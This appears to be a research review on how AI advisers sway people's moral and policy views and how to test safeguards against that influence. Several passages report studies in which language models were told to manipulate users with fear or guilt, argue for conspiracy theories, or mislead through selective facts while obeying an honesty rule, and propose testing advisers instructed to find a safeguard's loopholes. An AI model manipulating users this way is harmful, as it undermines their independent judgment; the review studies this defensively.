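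People may remember a counterargument better if it is connected to the original message. In seven experiments with 3,679 adults, Cialdini et al. (2021) designed replies to a dishonest rival so that seeing the rival's message would remind people of the reply. These replies had a lasting effect on people's judgments and political donations. An adviser could similarly put an objection in the same sentence as its recommendation: "I'd donate, unless your sister's kidney disease means she may need yours." Nobody has tested whether this works when the adviser is countering its own recommendation.

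The last option is to ask for the user's view before giving any advice. In one comparison in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people withheld judgment 35 percent of the time without AI advice but only 1 percent of the time with it, or 7 percent when they were also rewarded for accuracy. The questions had right answers, but being unsure is often reasonable on a moral question too, and an adviser that speaks first may cause people to skip being unsure.

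Researchers often use this format because it lets them compare people's answers before and after the advice. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) did this with advice from several AIs. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also shows the AI's answer before its explanation, so researchers can see whether people change their minds before reading any reasons.

People who state a view first can still be influenced. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, the experimenter reminded people of their first answer just before they read the AI's case against it, and about a third still reversed it. In the dilemma about diverting the trolley, people who had been less confident were more likely to reverse, while general trust in AI made no detectable difference. Everyone in the study stated a view first, so it can't show whether more people would have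 reversed without doing so.

Before the woman considering a kidney donation reads anything, an adviser could ask her to answer yes, no or "I don't know", and to write down two reasons to donate and two reasons not to, starting with the side she finds less appealing. If query theory is right, the adviser's arguments should then be less likely to crowd out her own reasons. She may also mention something the adviser doesn't know, such as a brother with failing kidneys.

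## Training people to recognize framing or having the adviser correct it

The woman considering a kidney donation could think of the opposing reasons herself, or the adviser could list them for her. Similarly, people can learn to spot a one-sided description and restate it from the other side, or the adviser can correct it before anyone reads it. The skill would protect people from every adviser, including a dishonest one, while a correction helps only if the adviser chooses to make it. But people have to be able to learn the skill, and even the group most likely to have it doesn't seem to have it.

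### Philosophers and the disease problem

*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Nearly all the philosophers had doctorates, and about a fifth were professors who specialized in ethics.

Each person chose between a certain and a risky rescue in two emergencies, a disease that would otherwise kill 800 people or a nuclear accident that would otherwise kill 600. In one emergency the options gave the number of people saved, and in the other the number who would die. The table shows how often people took the risk in whichever emergency they read first:

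| | "Die" wording | "Saved" wording | Frame gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 79% | 32% | 47 points |
| Other academics | 83% | 43% | 40 points |

The philosophers' gap was slightly larger, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Of the philosophers, 62 percent said they were familiar with framing effects and 13 percent considered themselves experts on them, yet the wording influenced both groups about as much as it influenced their colleagues. Only about 65 philosophers called themselves experts, so a modest benefit from expertise could have gone unnoticed.

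Schwitzgebel and Cushman also made half of the participants pause for at least 15 seconds before answering, and asked them to think of arguments on both sides and of how they might respond to "different ways of describing the case". They took almost twice as long to answer, but the framing affected their answers no less. A developer could easily add a similar reminder to every answer, but this result suggests it would achieve little. The researchers didn't ask anyone to write out the other wording, though, so many people may have spent the extra time thinking about something else.

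The second emergency always came with the opposite wording, and answers to it were closer to an even split. Fewer people took the risk under the "die" wording when it came second than when it came first, and more did under the "saved" wording. This narrowed the gap between the two wordings, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman count it as a second bias, because people answered the same words differently depending on what they had just read. Some may have tried to be consistent with their first answer, while others may have become unsure. A designer would seem to want a narrower gap from showing both wordings, but the averages can't show whether people thought the choice through or were just swayed by each wording in turn.

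The narrowing is also evidence against Mandel's suggestion that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". If they did, the wording should have had the same effect both times.

The same people also judged two versions of the trolley dilemma, one about diverting a boxcar and the other about pushing a hiker in front of it or dropping a person into its path through a trapdoor. They rated diverting the boxcar 3.2 on average when they read about it first and 4.2 when they read about it second, on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). When diverting came first, 24 percent gave pushing and diverting the same rating, compared with 45 percent when it came second. Specialists in ethics showed no sign of being less affected. An adviser that compares cases to help someone think about a moral question can therefore influence whether the cases seem alike by choosing their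 order.

### What training achieves

A philosophy degree includes little practice in resisting framing effects, so lessons aimed at particular biases might do better. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomized trials of such lessons, with 10,941 students. In the 41 studies whose results could be combined, the lessons reduced bias by about a quarter of a standard deviation on average (g = 0.26, 95 percent confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39). About 57 percent of the time, a random student who had taken the lessons would show less bias than a random student who hadn't.

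Even this small benefit is uncertain. Every trial had an unclear or high risk of bias, and some unsuccessful trials may not have been published. The researchers also question whether the students would use their training outside the classroom.

Michael Noetel, one of the researchers, says in a University of Queensland statement (2025) that practice with feedback works better than lessons that only explain what a bias is. The article itself leaves open which teaching methods work best. *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, the researchers' informal account of the project, reports that training worked well against overconfidence but hardly changed confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. That is discouraging for efforts to train an adviser's users, because users who have just accepted a recommendation are prone to favor evidence that supports it.

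Three studies tested people again weeks or months after training:

- Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, had people in Pittsburgh play an educational computer game for about an hour or watch a 30-minute video.
- Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015), in *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?*, gave Hungarian students a three-hour session on ten biases.
- Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, followed American students who took a semester-long critical thinking class.

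| | Delay before the last test | Was framing tested? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morewedge and colleagues | 2 or 3 months | No | Bias 19 to 35 percent lower than before training |
| Aczel and colleagues | 4 weeks | Yes | No significant improvement on framing; some on statistical problems |
| Bishop and colleagues | 16 months | No | Large improvements on four of five biases |

Only one of the three, by Aczel and colleagues, tested framing, and it found no benefit (p = 0.59). The test was weak because it had about 50 students in each group and measured framing with a single multiple-choice question that had one correct answer. It didn't compare people who had read different wordings, so it couldn't measure a frame gap. The students also seem to have overrated the training, as 46 percent of those who received it said they had since made everyday decisions differently.

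Experiments by Morewedge and colleagues show that recognizing a bias and resisting it are different skills. In their first game, players search for a missing neighbor, make judgments that invite bias, and then learn how biased they were. Other participants watched a video that explains the same biases with acted examples. Immediately afterward, viewers were better than players at recognizing biases and telling them apart, but players' own bias had fallen by 46 percent and viewers' by only 19 percent. Neither experiment included an untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a similar test twice.

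The class that Bishop and colleagues studied started with easy cases, which led students to commit to a rule, such as ignoring money they can't get back. Students spent the rest of the semester learning to recognize harder cases where the rule applied. On a scale from 1 (no reason) to 7 (very strong reason), they rated lost money as a reason to continue with a plan at 5.4 before the class and 1.4 after it, while students in other philosophy classes stayed at about 5.5. However, students chose their own classes, and only 28 of the 113 who took the training answered the final survey. Those 28 had also become somewhat more skeptical of one sound argument.

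More researchers have studied framing in medicine. *Debiasing Health-Related Judgments and Decision Making* (2017) reviewed 87 studies, 14 of them on framing effects. Across all the biases, 60 of the 87 were at least partly successful, but many of them used visual aids or other changes to the information rather than training. According to Thompson (2023), teachers of future health workers have mostly judged students' progress by tests and personal reflection, and rarely by how they performed in real workplaces.

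It is probably harder to train people to recognize framing than the biases covered in the critical thinking class. Money that someone can't recover should never count as a reason to continue, so a teacher can mark an answer wrong if it relies on that reason. In the disease problem, the mistake is switching programs when the wording changes, so a teacher can't detect it from a single answer.

People seem to learn good judgment only where they can find out that they were wrong. Axt and To (2024), in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, give the example of weather forecasters, who soon learn whether it rained and judge the chance of rain very accurately. But on general knowledge questions, forecasters were more overconfident than university students. Someone who asks an adviser what they owe an aging parent may never get such feedback. A trainer could still check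 whether trainees had stated both halves of a figure or noticed a missing consideration, without judging their conclusions.

### Considering the opposite

People might need less training to ask themselves a simple question. In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty studies of whether it deters murder. People tend to find such studies more convincing when they like the results. Telling participants to be as fair as a judge did little to reduce this bias, but asking themselves whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had found the opposite did reduce it.

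Axt and To describe this method, known as considering the opposite, as widely successful. In one experiment they review, people became less overconfident about trivia after listing reasons why their answers might be wrong. In another, people made better estimates by averaging their own guess with that of an imagined person who disagreed with them. But the opposing possibility has to be believable. Asking people to explain a relationship they found implausible did not reduce their bias.

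Psychologists have several explanations for why the method works. People may average the two possibilities, become less certain and choose the middle, or judge each possibility by how easily they can imagine it. The first two would make people's answers more moderate even if they hadn't weighed any reasons.

Recent results are mixed. In Wong (2024), *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, 406 people with experience of evaluating suppliers rated a toy manufacturer's supplier. They first saw the supplier's earlier score for cost, which was either 8 or 2 out of 9. This tested anchoring, the tendency to rely too much on a number that one has just seen. Some people then gave two reasons why the earlier score was too high or too low. Others, before seeing that score, imagined the best and worst possible suppliers. Everyone said how likely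 they were to use the supplier again:

| | Earlier score high | Earlier score low | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No technique | 73.5% | 60.1% | 13.4 points | 66.8% |
| Considering the opposite | 68.2% | 65.9% | 2.3 points | 67.1% |
| Imagining the best and worst | 76.6% | 72.5% | 4.1 points | 74.5% |

Wong concludes that considering the opposite works against high anchors but not low ones, because the rise from 60.1 to 65.9 percent with a low anchor narrowly missed statistical significance. The gap between the high-anchor and low-anchor results looks more encouraging, since considering the opposite removed most of it without changing the average. Imagining the best and worst suppliers also narrowed the gap, but it raised the average by almost eight points, so people relied less on the earlier score but were pushed toward the supplier. On the cost rating, considering the opposite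 reduced the gap only from about 1.6 to 1.0 points on the nine-point scale, which could be due to chance.

The instructions also told people which way to correct. Those who had seen a high score had to explain why it was too high, and those who had seen a low score why it was too low. An adviser that recommends surgery can ask the patient for reasons against it, but it can't write such a prompt for a slant it hasn't noticed in its own answer.

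### Writing counterarguments or reading them

An adviser who wants people to consider the opposite view can either ask them to think of arguments for it or supply those arguments. Siebert and Siebert (2023), in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, compared the two approaches. They asked 366 people whether firefighters who take risks are better at their job than those who avoid them, then had everyone read about a study showing that risk-takers are better. They then revealed that they had invented the study, but 251 people still leaned further toward its conclusion than they had at the start.

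One group of these people wrote at least three arguments for the opposite view, after seeing an example. Another read three such arguments and had time to think about them. A third read a short explanation of belief perseverance, the tendency to hold on to a belief after its basis has gone, and a fourth filled in an unrelated questionnaire. The table gives average opinions on a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 means that risk-takers do much better. The last column shows how much of the false study's remaining influence disappeared:

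| | At the start | After the retraction | At the end | Influence removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote counterarguments | 4.01 | 5.33 | 4.78 | 42% |
| Read counterarguments | 3.99 | 5.40 | 3.87 | 109% |
| Read about the bias | 3.97 | 5.32 | 4.73 | 44% |
| Unrelated questionnaire | 4.06 | 5.27 | 5.25 | 2% |

Compared with the unrelated questionnaire, giving people counterarguments had by far the largest effect (d = 1.36). Having them write their own (0.43) and having them read about the bias (0.44) helped about equally. Siebert and Siebert suggest that some people found it hard to think of arguments or were unwilling to make the effort, and they recommend supplying the arguments where possible.

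This recommendation is less convincing when applied to an adviser. The supplied arguments moved people 1.5 points, about as far as the false study had left them from their original opinion. Nobody gave the same arguments to people who had never read the false study. If those people would have moved too, the nearly perfect correction was two separate effects of similar size in opposite directions. The average did end slightly below its starting point, although this could be chance.

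An adviser has less control over arguments that people write themselves, though these are weaker. The topic may also matter, because few people have strong opinions about firefighters' attitudes to risk. Someone deciding whether to move a parent into a care home has probably already thought of several arguments on each side, so asking for those arguments might work better than it did here. But people who care more may resist both kinds of argument.

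The short explanation of the bias worked surprisingly well, given how little knowing about framing effects helped the philosophers. One difference is that Siebert and Siebert told people exactly which information to disregard, whereas a person who reads "90 percent survive" has nothing to disregard, because the statement is true.

### Better skills or better presentation

Researchers disagree about whether to put more effort into improving people's skills or into changing how choices are presented to them. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein call the second approach choice architecture, which means arranging options or information so that people choose better without having to learn anything. Ralph Hertwig and Till Grüne-Yanoff have argued for more attention to "boosts", which build skills that people can use for their own purposes.

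Fuel economy shows what each approach offers. Over 100 miles, replacing a car that gets 16 miles per gallon with one that gets 20 saves 1.25 gallons, while going from 34 to 50 saves about 0.94, though many people assume the reverse. A label in gallons per 100 miles makes this easier to see, even for buyers who never learn why miles per gallon is misleading. But those buyers may make the same mistake at the next dealer if it lists only miles per gallon, whereas buyers who have learned to divide 100 by that figure can make the comparison themselves.

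Supporters of choice architecture say that it is cheap and doesn't need people's time or attention. It can also help highly trained people. According to Morewedge and colleagues, simple pictures of risk help experts as well as novices. Critics reply that it usually fixes one decision at a time and that it depends on someone else's view of what people should choose.

The evidence can't yet settle whether it is better to train people to recognize framing or to have the adviser correct it. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions* (Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti, 2024) reviewed 100 experiments, of which 32 tested ways to improve people's thinking, 62 tested choice architecture and 6 combined the two, but none compared them directly. The review also left out experiments in which the best option depended on a person's own preferences, so it provides little evidence about moral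 choices.

Fasolo and colleagues propose that improving people's thinking suits complicated or uncertain decisions, where nobody has yet worked out the best answer. Choice architecture, such as setting a default, suits simpler, stable decisions where the designer already knows what people should choose. By this reasoning, most moral questions call for better thinking, because an adviser would have to settle the question before arranging the options to favor the right answer.

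But an adviser can change how a choice looks without favoring an answer. Giving both halves of a figure doesn't require a view about which treatment is better. In DeKay's experiment, complete descriptions removed more than half of the frame gap, even though readers had received no training. For equivalency framing, the evidence for correcting the wording is therefore much better than the evidence for training. Emphasis framing is different because the adviser has to choose what to add.

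People can also learn to reframe information themselves. Axt and To describe an experiment in which some participants learned to solve probability problems using counts, such as 10 in every 1,000 women, and others using percentages. Those who learned with counts did better overall, remembered more and applied the method more successfully to new problems. An adviser's users could learn to turn "cuts deaths by a third" into the number of deaths per 100 patients with and without the treatment. That skill would also help them with advertisements and news reports.

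### What each approach costs

Training takes time, and its effects fade. In Morewedge and colleagues' experiments, the reduction in bias from the games fell from 46 to 35 percent over two months in one experiment and from 32 to 24 percent over three months in the other. It is harder to predict whether training will carry over to new tasks. Business students who had trained with one of these games later did better on a case study that invites confirmation bias, but the forecasters' skill at predicting rain did not improve their answers to general knowledge questions. Framing is hard to recognize in a new setting because a one-sided description often looks like an ordinary sentence.

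Correction works immediately and takes little effort from the user, but it leaves people dependent on the adviser whose influence is in question. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one-sided wording creates a frame gap of 20 points. Training reduces the gap to 16 points with any adviser, while correction reduces it to 4, but only with the nine in ten advisers who do it properly. The average gap with correction is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 20 = 5.6 points, much lower than with training. But clients of the tenth adviser, who most need a safeguard, still face the full 20 points.

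People may also grow more dependent on the adviser over time. A user who always receives complete descriptions gets no practice in noticing incomplete ones, and may assume that any description from the adviser is complete. This matters much more for someone who plans to discuss moral questions with an adviser for years than for a patient with one decision to make this week.

Training doesn't remove this dependence if the adviser is also the trainer, because the adviser could teach users to notice only the tricks it doesn't use. For example, it could train them to ask for the other half of a statistic but never mention that the order of examples can change their judgment. A school or an independent organization would be a safer teacher, although it would also have to decide what counts as a bias. Training can also make people too suspicious, as it may have done to the students who became more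 skeptical of a sound argument.

### Rewording the choice before the adviser does

A hybrid would have the adviser ask people to reword a choice before it shows them its own version. Fasolo and colleagues found six experiments that combined approaches, but their results were mixed and none tested this hybrid. One successful design, for a decision about transportation, helped people articulate what they valued and then showed them their priorities visually. Another experiment combined training with changes to how the options were arranged, but the training didn't have the desired effect.

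Suppose a trustee of a charity writes, "Without treatment, 900 people will go blind. Our safe program will save the sight of 300 of them. The other has one chance in three of saving everyone's sight and otherwise saves nobody's. Which should we fund?" The adviser could respond in five steps:

1. Ask what happens to the people that the description of each program leaves out. The trustee should write that 600 go blind under the safe program, and that under the other there are two chances in three that all 900 do.
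2. Check whether the numbers are right and complete, without commenting on which program looks better.
3. Ask what a colleague who disagreed with the trustee would mention first.
4. Show the adviser's own version, with both outcomes for each program, and point out anything that either of them had missed.
5. Give a recommendation, if the trustee wants one, and ask for the best reason against it.

The first two steps provide the feedback that moral questions usually lack, because they concern the description rather than the decision. They also require the trustee to write something down, which the philosophers didn't have to do during their pause. The third step is less reliable, since the trustee may not know what a colleague would say. In the fourth step, the adviser still decides what counts as missing. The last step calls for only one reason, because asking for many might backfire.

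Nobody has tested this procedure, and the results for self-written arguments suggest that its effect would be modest without the fourth step. The procedure would also annoy people who want a quick answer. The adviser could let them skip to its complete description, which is better than leaving them with the original wording.

The adviser can gradually do less for people who come back often. After a few conversations, it could leave out the first question and see whether the trustee supplies the missing numbers anyway. If they do, it can stop asking; otherwise it can bring the question back, perhaps using a description the trustee has brought from elsewhere, such as a fundraising letter or another adviser's answer.

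## Testing whether a safeguard reduced the adviser's influence

Nobody has tested the rewording procedure for the trustee or several other safeguards from earlier sections. The obvious test is to add a safeguard for some of an adviser's users and check whether their views end up closer to those of people who got no advice, but a safeguard can pass this test just by pushing everyone's views in one direction.

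Suppose people read about a man who promised his dying mother never to sell her house but now needs money for his daughter's education. They rate from 0 to 100 how strongly they agree that he should keep the house. The average rating is 50 among people without an adviser and 58 among users of an adviser that leans toward keeping the house. With safeguard A, the users' average is 50, so the safeguard appears to have completely removed the adviser's influence.

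### Crossing the adviser's leaning with the safeguard

A better test also includes an adviser that leans toward selling. Researchers randomly assign people to one of five groups: either adviser with the safeguard, either adviser without it, or no adviser. These invented results compare safeguard A with another one, B:

| | Adviser leans toward keeping | Adviser leans toward selling | Adviser gap | Midpoint |
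|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 58 | 43 | 15 | 50.5 |
| Safeguard A | 50 | 35 | 15 | 42.5 |
| Safeguard B | 52 | 49 | 3 | 50.5 |

Safeguard A lowered both averages by 8 points, so the gap between them stayed the same. Perhaps it adds a moving paragraph about the daughter whichever way the adviser leans, which would cancel the first adviser's influence but add to the second's. Safeguard B narrowed the gap by 12 points, from 15 (58 − 43) to 3 (52 − 49).

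Comparison with the unadvised group, which this calculation leaves out, can reveal a slant that both advisers share. If unadvised people had averaged 42 instead of 50, the midpoint without a safeguard would have been 8.5 points above their average. Safeguard A would then have removed nearly all of the shared slant without reducing the gap, while safeguard B would have reduced the gap without removing the shared slant.

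The search experiment by Xu and colleagues had a similar setup and covered four issues. A designer should also test a safeguard on several questions, because one that works for a question about promises may fail for a question about charity.

### How many people the test needs

Suppose a safeguard reduces the adviser gap by 4 points, and individual answers have a standard deviation of 25. If each of the four advised groups has n people, the variance of each group's average is 25² ÷ n. The reduction in the gap combines four averages, and their variances add up even where the calculation subtracts one average from another. The standard error of the reduction, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is therefore

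√(4 × 25² ÷ n) = 50 ÷ √n

A two-sided test at the 5 percent level counts a result as significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80 percent chance of getting such a result, the true reduction must be another 0.84 standard errors away, or 2.8 in total. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, uses the same figure. So:

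4 = 2.8 × 50 ÷ √n

√n = 35

n = 1,225

The four advised groups need 4,900 people altogether, and an unadvised group of the same size brings the total to 6,125. Detecting Safeguard B's reduction of 12 points would take only 137 people per advised group, because an effect three times as large requires a ninth as many people.

Detecting the original 15-point gap would take 44 people per group, so researchers who base the second experiment's sample size on the first's will recruit far too few people. According to Data Colada, another statistics blog, testing whether something removes an effect takes at least twice as many people per group as detecting the effect did. If it removes only 70 percent of the effect, the test takes four times as many.

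With 100 people per group, researchers would detect a true 4-point reduction only about one time in eight. An observed reduction would have to be at least 9.8 points to be significant, more than twice the true size. Researchers can also be misled if they test the gap separately with and without the safeguard. Suppose the gap is 5 points without it (p = 0.04) and 4 points with it (p = 0.10). Only the first gap is significant, but the two differ by just one point, which could easily be chance.

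A study can save money by also asking participants for their views before they get the advice. If these first answers correlate at 0.8 with the final ones, adjusting for them cuts the number of participants needed from 1,225 to 441 per group. But the result would then apply to people who have already stated a view, and they may respond to advice differently from people who haven't.

### Experiments that come close

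Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran something close to a crossed test. Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and GPT-4o argued either for it or against it. Without a rule requiring honesty, belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when GPT-4o argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against it, a gap of 24.8 points. When the instructions required accurate and truthful arguments, belief rose by 4.55 points or fell by 10.98, and the gap shrank to 15.5. About four-fifths of that reduction came from the smaller rise in belief when GPT-4o argued for the theory.

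The midpoint also moved, from about half a point below people's starting beliefs to about three points below. This shift counts in the rule's favor because an automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false. On a moral question, it would be harder to tell whether such a shift was an improvement. The comparison is also weaker than a crossed test because the researchers recruited separate samples with and without the rule. They also didn't include an unadvised group, because earlier control groups had barely changed their beliefs.

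In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) warned participants that language models may persuade or manipulate if prompted to, and may emphasize one side of an issue. Among 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced attitude change by 48 percent (95 percent confidence interval 37 to 60). The size of the benefit depends on how the results are pooled. In points, the reduction was about 2.1, or a quarter of the average 8.4-point movement without the warning. Still, this is much more encouraging than the general warning in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, which had almost no effect. Adding which side the model would argue for made no significant difference.

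The researchers had the model argue against each person's initial view, but randomized its direction for people who started near the middle. If the warning prompted people to state their own opinions more strongly, that would therefore look the same as resisting the model. If the researchers had randomized the direction for everyone, this effect would have been equal in both groups and canceled out of the adviser gap.

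### An adviser that persuades within the rules

A safeguard may do well in a test only because the adviser wasn't told to get around it. Researchers should therefore repeat the crossed test with advisers told to move people as far as possible while obeying every rule of the safeguard. Advisers in the groups without the safeguard need the same instruction to persuade. If safeguard B reduces the gap from 15 to 3 points with ordinary advisers, but only from 24 to 20 with advisers told to persuade, it protects people from careless slant but does little against deliberate persuasion.

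*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a related experiment by Google DeepMind researchers. In it, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India considered questions about public policy, investments or food supplements. Some talked to a version of Gemini 3 Pro that had a hidden goal and was told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Others talked to a version that had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive or invent misinformation. The rest read one-sided information cards.

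On public policy, 30.3 percent of the first version's responses contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8 percent of the second's. Yet both versions changed people's views more often than the cards did, and the difference between the two versions was not significant. A designer therefore can't judge a safeguard by how well the adviser's answers comply with it. The rule mattered more in other areas, such as supplements, where people were more likely to switch their preference if the model had instructions to manipulate.

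Costello and colleagues found that a model can also mislead people while following an honesty rule. The rule cut the share of clearly false claims among those supporting conspiracy theories from 22.8 to 5.9 percent. In about 15 percent of conversations under the rule, the model didn't argue for the theory at all, and belief in it fell. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect on belief was still 64 percent as large as without the rule, because it selected suggestive facts and left out their context. A safeguard that requires a counterargument has a similar weakness, because the adviser can choose one that users will reject.

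The persuading adviser should be good at changing people's minds. In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the most persuasive settings would move people 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for their average condition. Researchers could try several sets of instructions for the adviser, keep the one that produces the widest gap under the safeguard, and measure that gap again with new participants, because the widest of several gaps is probably wide partly by luck. The transcripts may then show which loophole the adviser used.

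### Wording, time and the opposing case

The wording of the rating question can favor one answer. Researchers should therefore have half of each group rate "He should keep the house" and the other half rate "He should sell the house", then subtract the second set of ratings from 100. If safeguard B leaves a gap of 3 points under the first wording and 13 under the second, it has mostly changed how people respond to one of the two sentences. A test of ordinary size will detect only large differences of this kind, since detecting a 4-point difference would take eight groups of 2,450 people. The researchers can also vary how users phrase their question to the adviser, since that may change the advice.

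A delayed follow-up shows whether the safeguard still makes a difference after the advice's effect has begun to fade. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) describes an experiment on immigration with a follow-up five weeks later. A video of a human advocate moved people 0.35 scale points at first and 0.20 at the follow-up, and conversations with a chatbot had effects similar to the video's both times. Suppose the adviser gap shrinks from 15 to 6 points without a safeguard but grows from 3 to 5 with one. The safeguard's benefit then falls from 12 points to 1. If half the participants don't return for the follow-up, researchers have to recruit twice as many at the start.

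The last check is whether people can state the case against their own conclusion. They could write the best argument for the other side after giving their final rating, since writing it earlier could change that rating. People who hold the opposing view could then judge the argument, as in an ideological Turing test. A smaller gap between the groups is less impressive if neither can do this, because they may have moved toward the middle without understanding the dispute. If the gap remains but both groups state the other side well, they have at least heard it and still disagree.

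### Comparing advice with deliberative polls

The crossed test measures how much people's views depend on their adviser, but not whether those views are good. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes using deliberative polls as a yardstick for whether views are good. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens answer a survey, read balanced briefing papers, discuss an issue in small groups and question experts, then answer the same survey again.

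Hewitt and colleagues took 65 policy questions from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. They had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six language models that had not been told to persuade them. About three-quarters discussed one of the policy topics, and the rest talked about travel.

Opinions tended to shift in the same direction after the AI conversations as they had in the polls. This held for questions about American politics (p = 0.02) and about how chatbots should behave (p = 0.01), but not for people who had talked about travel. Views also became slightly more spread out after the AI conversations, whereas deliberation had brought them closer together. This increase in spread was not significantly different from that in the travel group (p = 0.07). Unlike the polls, the AI conversations did not narrow the difference between Democrats and Republicans.

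All six models influenced people in much the same way, so the gap between any two of them would probably have been small even if they shared a slant. An outside standard like this one can reveal a shared slant, but it can't replace the crossed test. If a deliberative poll about the man's promise moved people from 50 to 42, safeguard A would look excellent because its midpoint is 42.5, even though its users would still be 15 points apart. A correlation across 65 questions could also hide a strong push on one of them, such as a question that affects the developer's profits.

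The comparison assumes that deliberative polls change opinions legitimately. Hewitt and colleagues argue that people who disagree about a policy can still accept the procedure, and that participants learn facts, meet opponents and change their minds for reasons they endorse. Some evidence supports this. Westwood (2015), in *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*, recorded who said what to whom at one national event, and found that well-justified arguments between participants consistently predicted changes of opinion. Fishkin and Luskin (2005), in *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, conclude that the process neither biases nor polarizes opinions, but James Fishkin developed the process, so this is not an independent assessment.

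Neblo points out in *Change for the Better?* that the case for deliberation depends on opinions changing through the right mechanisms, which little research has tested directly. Gastil et al. propose in *Is Deliberation Neutral?* looking for patterns across many polls, because a subtle political bias might be invisible in any single one. Moderators could also influence the outcome, and Spada and Vreeland (2010) describe their role as under-examined in *Participatory Decision Making*. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to choose the briefing material, that older polls go out of date, and that the whole approach comes from Western liberal democracy.

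The premise is reasonable enough that agreement with a poll is mildly reassuring on questions of public policy. But agreement doesn't show that the AI changed people's minds in the way deliberation does, and deliberation is legitimate because of how it changes minds. Disagreement is a reason to read the conversations before blaming the model, because they may contain a good point that wasn't in the briefing papers. Most private moral questions have no poll to compare with.

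### When a remaining gap reflects good reasons

A gap can also remain because one adviser gave a good reason that the other left out. Suppose the mother asked for the promise because her younger son was living in the house, and he has since moved abroad. Only the adviser that favors selling mentions this. Its users have good reason to care less about the promise, so their change of view is not a sign of manipulation.

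To test this explanation, researchers could give a new group every reason from both advisers, in random order and without a recommendation. If this group averages about 43, like the users of the adviser that favors selling, then informed people tend to end up there, and the other adviser's users average 58 because their adviser left out a reason. If the new group averages about 50, something else is causing the difference between the two advisers' users, such as tone, order or the recommendation itself. The researchers also have to check that the omitted reason is true and relevant, since bad reasons can persuade people too.

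Reasons clearly influence some beliefs. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI that gave people relevant facts and counterarguments without being told to persuade them reduced their belief in conspiracy theories by 11.6 points, about as much as an AI that was told to persuade. An AI told to persuade without using evidence or reasoned counterarguments had a much weaker effect.

Moral advice, by contrast, seems to influence people even without an argument. Krügel and colleagues asked participants whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to save five people. When ChatGPT's advice included an argument, 70 percent of those advised to push said yes, compared with 27 percent of those advised against it. Without the argument, the figures were 77 and 23 percent. If the arguments had produced the 43-point gap, removing them should have narrowed it. The gap was instead 54 points, though the increase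 could be due to chance.

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) found much the same with everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 or to a stranger for $300. Advice to choose the selfish option was no more persuasive with good reasons than with none. Absurd reasons, such as the claim that laptops might feel underappreciated, pushed people the other way. People apparently checked that the advice wasn't ridiculous and then deferred to it. A designer therefore needs evidence before attributing a remaining gap on a moral question to good reasons.

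Even when the gap comes from a good reason, there is a problem, because the other adviser's users never heard that reason. With a working omission disclosure, they would have learned about the younger son. Stopping the first adviser from mentioning him would also close the gap, but it would leave everyone less informed. Researchers who looked only at the gap couldn't tell these two remedies apart, but they could if they also compared the users with the group that read every reason.
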